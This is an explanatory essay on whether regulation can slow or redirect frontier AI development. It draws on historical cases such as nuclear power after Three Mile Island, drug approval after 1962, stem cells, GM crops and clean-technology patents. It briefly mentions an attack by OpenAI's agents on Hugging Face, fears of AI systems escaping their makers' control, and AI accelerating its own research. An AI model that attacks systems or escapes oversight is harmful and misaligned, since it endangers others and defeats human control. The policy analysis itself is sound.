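# Can regulation slow or redirect frontier AI, and do people underreact to risks they have not experienced?

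## What would it mean to slow or redirect AI development?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and to the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, with several Chinese developers some months behind. They train large models on text, code and other data, and sell access to them. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some of the companies' own leaders have argued about whether governments should slow or redirect this work. They worry about large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and AI systems that their makers can no longer control. Nobody has experienced the worst of these harms, so the debate about regulation also involves an older question about whether people prepare too little for dangers they haven't experienced and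 wait for a disaster before they act.

### Pace, direction, release and use

A rule about AI can affect the pace of development, meaning how fast the capabilities of the best systems improve, or its direction, meaning which capabilities, uses and safety properties developers work on. It can also change when a company releases a finished system, or set conditions on how people use the system after that. For example, a rule requiring companies to spend a quarter of their computing on safety research would affect direction, and a ban on letting software alone reject job applicants would restrict use.

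In much of the public debate, people confuse rules on using AI with rules on developing it. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, complains that people point to workable rules on the use of AI in hiring, lending or medical diagnosis, and then talk as if rules on development would work just as well. He does not object to rules on use, which are already in force in several places, but he thinks rules on development face much harder obstacles.

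Delaying the release of AI models is also different from slowing their development, as a case from 2026 shows. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks that year examining Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of the company's internal models had finished training between July and October and were still unreleased when METR reported in November. Anthropic's staff were already working with such models. In informal polls and interviews, those with access to the most capable one estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. People judge their own productivity badly, so this estimate deserves little weight. But if a law had made Anthropic wait six months before selling any of the three models, its researchers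 would still have carried on building successors while customers waited.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the same distinction. It counts limits on a company's computing, or on its use of AI to automate AI research, as pacing, but not longer safety testing before release. A long delay in release could still slow development indirectly, because sales help pay for chips and competitors would have fewer new models to learn from. However, a six-month delay in release could set capabilities back by much less than six months.

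Delaying the training of a model can delay dangerous capabilities by much less time. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and adopted a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help with research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much stronger slowdown, and his estimate comes from a simulation, so the exact number of days is uncertain. His reasoning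 is more reliable than the number, because a company that keeps improving its methods while it waits can start the later run from a better position. Anthropic also said it would use the six weeks to move technical staff onto security and alignment, the work of making an AI system's behaviour match human values. This redirection of staff may matter more than the delay.

### What goes into a frontier model

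The inputs are chips and the electricity to run them, algorithms, data, researchers, money and, lately, AI systems themselves. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, put rough growth rates on some of these. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Spending on the hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the computing needed for a given result, adds a factor of about 3 a year on older estimates and about 6 on a newer one. With the lower figure:

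1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. They warn that the true rate could be much higher or lower.

By the same arithmetic, if a government stopped the growth in hardware spending and nothing else changed, the other two factors would still multiply to a 4.5-fold gain a year, and a tenfold gain would take about 18 months instead of about 11. The freeze would probably slow progress by more than this, because researchers need chips to try out new algorithms, so the factors are not fully independent.

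Chips and power are the inputs that governments can monitor most easily. Few firms make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres need land, permits and grid connections. Koonin doubts that this helps much. He argues that a data centre for advertising differs from one for language models only in degree, and that from outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented machines looks just like weather forecasting. But an auditor with a legal right of entry can check how a company divides its computing, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) base their proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* on such checks. They think the US government could already make American companies slow down with almost no preparation. Koonin accepts that domestic oversight can make companies within a country more accountable, but argues that it cannot constrain the rest of the world. How much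 that matters depends partly on where the chips are. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI computing as the Chinese ones.

Algorithms and data are harder to control. Koonin points out that anyone can read the main methods in the open literature. The newest methods are in company code and known to employees, who take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. A government can count researchers and decide who gets a visa, but it cannot take away what they know. According to ChinaTalk, datasets and training environments that leading labs buy at a premium are often sold to other buyers months later for far less.

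In October 2026, Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing documents that it had chosen to delay training a new base model by more than a month. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, fairly objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Its author still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

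Governments have the least visibility into the newest input to AI development, AI systems that help build other AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next, the result is recursive self-improvement. METR's investigation is the best outside assessment of how far this has gone. The Indian Express reported that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, did not explain the acceleration.

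The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers. Some acceleration looks likely, but a doubling is only one reading of the data.

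Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that investigators found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended them by saying that the details could show competitors how to go faster. He also conceded, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that policymakers find it hard to gauge the rate of progress from outside.

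### The kinds of rule

Governments have a fairly short list of tools for acting on any of this.

- Under licensing, a company needs official permission before it trains or sells a system above some threshold.
- Under a testing rule, it must examine a model for dangerous abilities, or let someone else do so, and the government may be able to block a model that fails.
- A compute cap limits how much calculation a company may spend on one training run, or on AI research as a whole.
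- Liability makes a developer pay for harm that it causes by failing to take reasonable care.
- Disclosure rules oblige companies to report such things as safety plans, test results and accidents.
- Export controls restrict the sale of chips, or access to models, across borders.
- Subsidies pay for work that companies would otherwise neglect, such as safety research, though public money can speed AI up as easily as redirect it.

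A regulation's name does not determine which part of AI development it affects. Requiring a licence to train a model affects the pace of development, while requiring one to sell it may only change the release date. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. For a few weeks, the government was using a trade law to regulate the release of AI models.

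### From a six-month pause to pacing

The modern argument about slowing AI began on 22 March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale dangers from technology. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. By 5 May, the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

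People remember the letter for its call for a pause, which no leading lab followed, but a good part of it was about redirecting AI development. The signatories wanted developers to make existing systems safer and easier to interpret, and governments to set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, support auditing, establish liability and fund safety research.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks that a pause in 2023 "made little sense". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that researchers would have had little use for the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. This is a good argument against pausing to do laboratory research. It is weaker against the letter's other proposals, since a government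 could have started building a regulator or an auditing profession regardless of what GPT-4 could do.

By 2026 some of the pressure came from inside the industry. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a deliberate slowdown (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). Lifland and colleagues then defined pacing the frontier as moderating when AI systems above a given capability level come into existence, within one country or internationally.

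The target has shifted since 2023. The first letter asked for a pause, for a fixed number of months, on training runs above a certain level of power. The 2026 proposals focus more on how fast AI improves, and especially on AI that speeds up AI research. Amodei's September essay gave that acceleration and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face as its two reasons for slowing down. He insisted that pacing did not mean halting. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed his call, The Indian Express reported, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Later that month Trump and several company heads signed an accord on safety audits, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary.

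People who want a slowdown disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he again rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have gone further with a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Casar put it in a social media post included in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

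### Unprecedented risk and under-response

An unprecedented risk is a possible harm of a kind or size that the people deciding about it have never experienced, even if others have. For example, most officials in 2019 had never experienced a severe pandemic, although there had been many in history. With AI, the novelty may be mainly the size of the harm. Companies are familiar with hacking, but Amodei fears a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

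Under-response means doing less to prevent a harm than the evidence available at the time would justify. It is therefore judged by that evidence, not by what happens later. Suppose engineers have good grounds to think that a flood above five metres comes once in a thousand years, and a town builds its wall to five metres. If a six-metre flood comes the next spring, the town may still have decided well and been unlucky. A neighbouring town that had the same advice and built nothing under-responded, even though it stayed dry.

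Years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about how likely a rare one is. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. The chance of ten years without one is about 90% (0.99 to the tenth power) if the first expert is right, and about 99.9% if the second is. Someone who began with equal trust in both should therefore still give the first expert about a 47.5% chance of being right after a quiet decade. A catastrophe within the ten years would raise that figure to about 99%. It would be a good reason to revise the estimate of the danger, but not to blame people who had only the earlier evidence.

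Whether or not Amodei is right about the 2023 letter, he judges it in the right way, by asking what a pause could have achieved with the models and knowledge of that year. A critic would have to answer the same question, and pointing to the hacking incidents of 2026 would not be enough.

Frontier AI poses a further difficulty because the evidence "available at the time" was not available to everyone. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. By his account, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. A legislator who saw no reason to hurry in the summer of 2026 may have read the public evidence correctly. Whether that fully excuses the legislator depends on how easily the legislature could have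 found out more, for instance by requiring companies to let inspectors see their unreleased models.

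## Has regulation slowed technologies before?

Many people who doubt that governments can slow AI believe that if people can build a technology, sooner or later they will. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg discusses a careful version of this idea, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. But the conjecture doesn't say when. Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had not built most of it until 1991. A rule could delay a technology by thirty years without contradicting the conjecture, so the conjecture can't show that regulation is useless. Finding out whether rules cause delays, and how long they last, requires looking at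 particular technologies.

### Catalogues of restraint

Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, in which someone delayed, limited or gave up a technology they could have pursued. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. People in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

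Maas thinks the true number of cases is higher, because people remember the weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed, but forget projects that were cancelled at the planning stage. This is probably right, but estimating a success rate also requires counting the failures, and there were plenty. Sandberg describes how the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, because code is so easy to move across borders. Decades of prohibition haven't stopped people from making and using recreational drugs either, although prohibition has drastically reduced scientific research on these drugs.

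The main objection to the catalogue is that many of these technologies stalled because they worked badly or cost too much. For example, Maas says electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol engines as more masculine and wanted to go touring. The limited range of the batteries seems a much simpler explanation. Costs also helped end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate and that many of his cases need more analysis. He claims only that in "a few cases" people held back out of real concern about risks, treaties, their country's standing or public pressure. Those few cases refute the view that restraint never happens, but they make the figure of 160 much less impressive.

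AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, tries to get around the objection by including only technologies that someone had a large incentive to pursue. The group has investigated three:

- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even the experiments.
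- Nuclear power that some countries chose not to build would have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year and saved 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, could have saved 100,000 to 1 million lives during COVID-19, along with trillions of dollars.

These estimates are very rough, and they mostly count benefits to the public. A company that ran a challenge trial would collect only a small part of what the world gained from a shorter pandemic, and nobody has a geoengineering product to sell. The people who could have gone ahead had less reason to than the totals suggest. Nuclear power is a better test because electricity companies wanted reactors, ordered many of them, and left records of what they paid.

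### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US safety regulator, stopped issuing licences for a time and then introduced hundreds of new requirements, many of which applied to half-built plants.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* describes construction costs that Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. They used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest. For the United States, they compared reactors completed before the Three Mile Island accident with those under construction at the time and completed later. Nordhaus reports in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that the later group's median cost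 was 2.8 times as high and its median construction time 2.2 times as long.

According to the Cato Institute's *Would carbon tax rejuvenate nuclear energy*, costs had already risen by 190% among the 48 reactors that started construction from 1967 onwards and were completed before the accident. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore includes some of that trend as well as the accident's effect.

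Nordhaus replies that regulation drove much of the earlier increase too. A 1971 court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant forced the government to consider environmental law when licensing reactors. Licensing stopped for two years, and reactors finished under the new rules took over two years longer and cost about 25% more. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, adds that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and that builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. I expect such changes were expensive, but a 25% increase leaves most of the 190% rise unexplained.

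Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, sharply criticise the cost study. They object that overnight costs leave out interest, which a company that borrows billions must pay for every extra year of construction. If so, the figure of 2.8 understates how much more the later reactors cost. They agree that the accident raised costs, partly through regulation, but warn against overstating its effect. Hultman and Koomey (2013) had found that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, when the industry already faced serious economic and competitive problems.

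*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines the costs of 107 US plants. Costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, and they rose even among plants of the same standard design. For one common Westinghouse design, 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. According to a government cost database from the period, these had intertwined causes, including new safety rules, constant redesign, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low worker morale.

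Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated the effect of safety rules by studying the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety checks and inspections that interfered with work on site. They attributed about another 30% to research and redesign, and the rest to a decline in productivity that regulation did not directly require.

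The 30% applies only to the containment building, whose direct costs were 3 to 4% of plant costs in 1976 and 1987, though people often quote it as if it applied to the whole plant. Regulation's effect on that building could also be larger than 30%, because some of the redesign had safety goals and frequent rule changes may have contributed to the poor morale. However, workers surveyed at six plants attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools, which has little to do with safety rules.

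Comparisons with other kinds of construction help separate the effects of regulation from those of general inflation and bad management. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that productivity fell five to six times faster in nuclear construction than in the construction industry as a whole, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) links pro-environmental politics in a state to higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. The link is only a correlation, but a general rise in wages or steel prices should have raised the cost of both.

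Other countries built similar reactors without the same increase. Pielke reports that South Korea's costs fell by about half between its first reactor, begun in 1972, and those begun in 1997. Koomey and colleagues point out that the Korean figures come from the country's own nuclear utility and that nobody has independently audited them.

Regulation seems very likely to have made American reactors much slower and more expensive to build, adding to an increase that was already under way. No reliable figure exists for regulation's share of the total increase. The effect on electricity output took a long time to appear. According to Pielke, US nuclear generation more than doubled by 1990 as plants approved before 1977 came into service, and then no newly built reactor opened between 1996 and 2016. China had no nuclear power in 1993, but in 2025 it generated 62% as much as the US.

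Growth in the number of nuclear plants fell sharply after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, especially in democracies, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024). An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays and finds that countries kept older, less safe plants running for longer as a result.

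### New drugs after 1962

Since 1938, American drug companies had been required to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required them to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the regulator's approval before selling it. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman used data from before the change to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced each year without the new law, given the size of the market. He predicted about 40. The actual number was about 16, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

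He was comparing the actual United States with an imaginary one in which the old pattern continued. Critics noted that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, perhaps because companies had already made the easier discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, used Britain as the comparison. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs for a given amount of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If Britain shows what would have happened without the law, the law roughly halved the productivity of American research. But Britain is an imperfect comparison because it also tightened its drug controls in those years, though less strictly.

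The 1962 law mainly regulated the sale of drugs, but it probably slowed drug discovery too. Companies had to pay for longer trials before they earned anything, so fewer research projects were worth starting. Whether a rule on release affects the pace of development depends a good deal on how expensive the required tests are.

### Stem cells and genetically modified crops

Governments can also slow research by refusing to pay for it. In 2001 the US government limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed, though scientists could still use private money. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) tracks papers that built on important discoveries in the field, and compares American output with output abroad and in similar areas of biology. It estimates that American research fell 35 to 40% below the expected level.

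Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. After that, researchers at elite American universities and those with foreign partners made up much of it. Sandberg notes that private funding continued and that some states offered money to keep researchers from leaving. The main doubt about the estimate is whether the comparison fields show how stem cell research would have developed without the limit, since it was very new in 2001 and might have grown unevenly under any policy. Still, it is plausible that limiting one source of money delayed research and that well-connected scientists found ways around the limit within a few years.

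Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops have lasted much longer. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and several member states banned cultivation afterwards. In the United States, farmers now plant genetically modified varieties on over 90% of their maize and soybean land. In recent years, EU farmers have grown only one such crop on any scale, a type of insect-resistant maize. It grows mostly in Spain and covers around 1% of the EU's maize area or less.

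The law may not account for all of this huge difference. European shoppers disliked these foods and supermarkets refused to stock them, so farmers might have planted little even without restrictions. The rules and public opinion also reinforced each other. Some of the research moved abroad. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. Europe greatly slowed the use of the technology on its own land but had much less influence on its development elsewhere.

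### Apps and small French firms

Rules can slow innovation even when they aren't aimed at a particular technology. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gave people more control over their personal data and made companies responsible for handling it properly. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

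The study mainly compared the market before and after the law, because developers around the world sell to Europeans and no large group of apps was clearly unaffected. If Google changed its own policies at about the same time, the estimates would include the effect of those changes too. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The drop in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will become popular.

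*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) compares French firms just below 50 employees, the size at which many additional labour rules begin to apply, with other firms. If these rules discourage growth, firms just below the threshold should have less reason to innovate, because a successful invention might push them over it. These firms were less likely to innovate than the pattern among other firms would predict, and their innovation increased less when demand for their products grew.

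Aghion and colleagues used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules reduce total innovation in France by 5 to 6%. The evidence around the threshold is fairly convincing, but the national figure depends on the model's assumptions. Almost all of the lost innovations were small improvements. Firms that expected a large breakthrough pursued it anyway, presumably because the extra rules would cost them little compared with what they hoped to gain. A frontier AI company that expects enormous profits may respond to ordinary compliance costs in the same way.

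### Human reproductive cloning

Human reproductive cloning comes closest to complete restraint. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, most countries condemned or banned the cloning of people. Nobody has since credibly shown that they have cloned a human. Researchers and companies kept using the basic technique on animals, including monkeys, polo ponies and pets.

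Animal cloning is a rough comparison for human cloning, and it suggests that more than technical difficulty held people back. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the bans from that of weak demand. Sandberg thinks the restriction succeeded simply because very few people want the technology. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, and nobody is known to have done it there either, which supports his view. Cloning also carried a high risk of miscarriage and deformity, which would have put off most doctors and parents whatever the law allowed.

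Editing the genes of embryos is a useful contrast because people have more reason to want it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* mentions that a researcher in China did it before the authorities arrested him. The arrest may have discouraged others, but it came too late to prevent the first case.

### Which of these features does frontier AI have?

Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities or its use is obvious, when few people want it, or when decisions and enforcement happen at a single point. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, the incentives are strong, and many parties are involved. Of the cases in this section, nuclear power had the most visible facilities and cloning had the weakest demand.

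Like nuclear power, frontier AI needs a lot of capital and large sites, and it also needs chips that few firms can make. A regulator would therefore have a manageable number of firms to oversee, at least while the best models need so much computing.

Koonin's comparison with weather forecasting suggests that activity inside those sites is harder to see than the construction of a reactor. A finished model is also software that people can copy and send abroad, so controls on its spread could run into the same problem as the controls on encryption. AI Impacts argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation, because other countries find it easier to copy a technology once it exists. If that is right, rules would have the best chance of working before a company trains a dangerous model.

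Sandberg observes that researchers and companies are more sensitive to rules than criminals are, because they usually work openly, need funding and want to obey the law. This is currently true of frontier AI companies. AI Impacts argues that when regulation destroys a centre of innovation, the work usually doesn't move to another country, because it depends on an unusual concentration of skills, money and institutions. The evidence from other technologies is mixed. American stem cell research recovered largely within the United States, while European plant biotechnology partly moved across the Atlantic.

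Of the conditions that made past restraint easier, weak demand is the one frontier AI most clearly lacks. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a project took many years, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable along the way. AI companies earn money from each generation of models. Maas also wrote in 2022 that strong control by a single institution and public aversion were absent or weaker for AI. AI Impacts replied in 2023 that politicians can't be sure AI will deliver the promised wealth, and that the promises made about AI closely resemble the hype around other technologies. That reply has weakened as the revenue has come in.

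Regulation can slow a technology even when demand for it is strong. American utilities wanted nuclear power, and drug companies wanted new drugs. In both cases regulators could refuse permission to sell or operate the product, and the cost of meeting their requirements was large even compared with the expected profits. Most of the historical pauses that AI Impacts describes lasted around 50 years, far longer than the year or two that some supporters of pacing now want. But nuclear plants took five years or more to build, and construction delays of several years built up slowly, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. A regulator that took as long to write rules as the nuclear regulator did would be responding to models that companies had already replaced.

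## Has regulation changed the direction of technologies?

A government that can't slow a technology may still be able to change which version of it people develop. The best evidence comes from pollution control, because governments have taxed or limited emissions for decades and economists can count the patents companies filed in response.

### Why research tends to stay on one path

Directed technical change is the theory that researchers work on whatever they expect to pay best, so a policy that changes the payoffs also changes what they invent. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applies the theory to an economy that can run on "clean" or "dirty" machines. Each year, every scientist chooses one of the two technologies and tries to improve it. A scientist who succeeds raises a machine's quality by a fixed percentage and earns the profits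 from that machine for one year.

Because the percentage is fixed, a successful improvement adds more to a good machine than to a poor one, so past work on a technology makes further work on it more rewarding. A better technology also tends to have more users, and so a larger market for the next improvement. Prices have the opposite effect, because the output of the less developed technology is scarcer and more expensive, and the high price attracts researchers. When the two technologies can easily replace each other, as coal and solar power can, the first two effects outweigh the effect of prices, and research goes to the technology that is already ahead.

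For example, suppose the dirty technology has a quality of 100 and the clean one 50, and a year's work by all the scientists improves either by 10%. Suppose the return to research on each technology is proportional to the square of its quality. (This is roughly true in the model if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one technology replaces the other, is 4 and machines account for a third of production costs.) Dirty research is then about four times as profitable as clean research, so all the scientists choose it and the gap widens. A large enough subsidy for clean research would move them all to it. The table shows the quality of the clean technology, then the dirty one, if the government never pays the subsidy, starts at once, or waits five years.

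| Year | No subsidy | Subsidy from year 0 | Subsidy from year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 100 | 50 / 100 | 50 / 100 |
| 5 | 50 / 161 | 81 / 100 | 50 / 161 |
| 8 | 50 / 214 | 107 / 100 | 67 / 161 |
| 13 | 50 / 345 | 173 / 100 | 107 / 161 |
| 18 | 50 / 556 | 278 / 100 | 173 / 161 |

If the government starts subsidizing clean research at once, the clean technology is ahead after eight years. The government can then end the subsidy and the scientists will stay, because clean research now pays better even without it. If the government waits five years, it must pay the subsidy for 13 years and start with a larger one, because dirty research by then pays about ten times as much as clean research. The delay also means more lost growth. Improving the weaker technology adds little to output at first, so an economy that switches at once needs four years to grow as much as it would have in one year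 of dirty research, and an economy that switches five years later needs seven.

This result depends on the clean technology being a good replacement for the dirty one. If it is a poor replacement, progress in clean technology makes the economy richer, which increases use of the dirty input too, so the government has to intervene permanently. If each technology needs the other, a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on research, and only stopping growth prevents disaster in the model. Acemoglu and colleagues think that, realistically, clean energy is a good replacement for dirty energy. They recommend combining a research subsidy with a pollution tax, because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would harm current production needlessly.

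### Do higher prices change what companies invent?

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested the theory on 3,412 companies and individual inventors in the car industry between 1986 and 2005. Carmakers sell in different countries, so a fuel tax rise in one country matters more to some companies than to others. The study gave each company its own fuel price, averaged across countries and weighted mainly by where the company had patented before 1986. It counted electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and combustion engines as dirty, and included only inventions patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan, which excludes most trivial ones.

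A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Companies also tended to keep patenting the kind of technology they had patented before. A company with a 10% larger stock of clean patents filed about 3% more new clean ones, and a company with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents filed nearly 6% more new dirty ones. Companies produced more clean patents if their inventors worked in countries where other firms did a lot of clean research.

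Aghion and colleagues then simulated when the stock of clean patents would overtake the dirty stock. With fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, this happened well after 2030. With a permanent, worldwide 40% rise in fuel prices, it happened in 2020. As the theory predicts, the price rise had much less effect when they removed the influence of past research from the model. They describe the simulation as a rough exploration, and it should carry less weight than the estimates.

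In one shorter, 15-year sample, higher fuel prices raised clean patenting only under the study's preferred statistical method. Two standard alternatives showed no clear increase in clean patents, though they did show a fall in dirty ones. Under all three methods, clean patents rose relative to dirty ones when fuel became more expensive. The evidence that higher fuel prices changed the direction of innovation is therefore stronger than the evidence that they led companies to invent more clean technology.

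The European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005, requires power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Because the market covers only plants above a certain size, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, could compare regulated companies with similar companies whose plants were too small to be covered. They estimated that the market raised low-carbon patenting among the regulated companies by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patents. Those companies file only a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, so the total rose by just under 1%. Permits were very cheap for part of the period, and a higher price might well have had a larger effect.

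### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

Governments can also set a legal standard that existing technology cannot meet, so that companies must invent a way to comply. Economists call this technology forcing. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is probably the most famous example, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016).

Carmakers had shown little interest in pollution control before then. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of conspiring to hold it back, and they settled the case without admitting guilt. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Time for a U-Turn* (2017) credits California with overcoming their resistance through their suppliers. In 1964 the state approved exhaust devices made by independent firms, and this approval made such devices compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers had said they needed more time, but they soon announced that they could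 meet the deadline with their own equipment.

The 1970 law required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxide by 1976. Carmakers missed both deadlines. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave them another year for the first two pollutants but set interim limits for 1975. Further extensions followed, and Congress eventually loosened the nitrogen oxide limit. But the interim limits were strict enough that most carmakers fitted catalytic converters, which turn harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones. The first type came in 1975, and a better one that also treated nitrogen oxides came in 1981, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). That report draws on *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005), a case study of the law.

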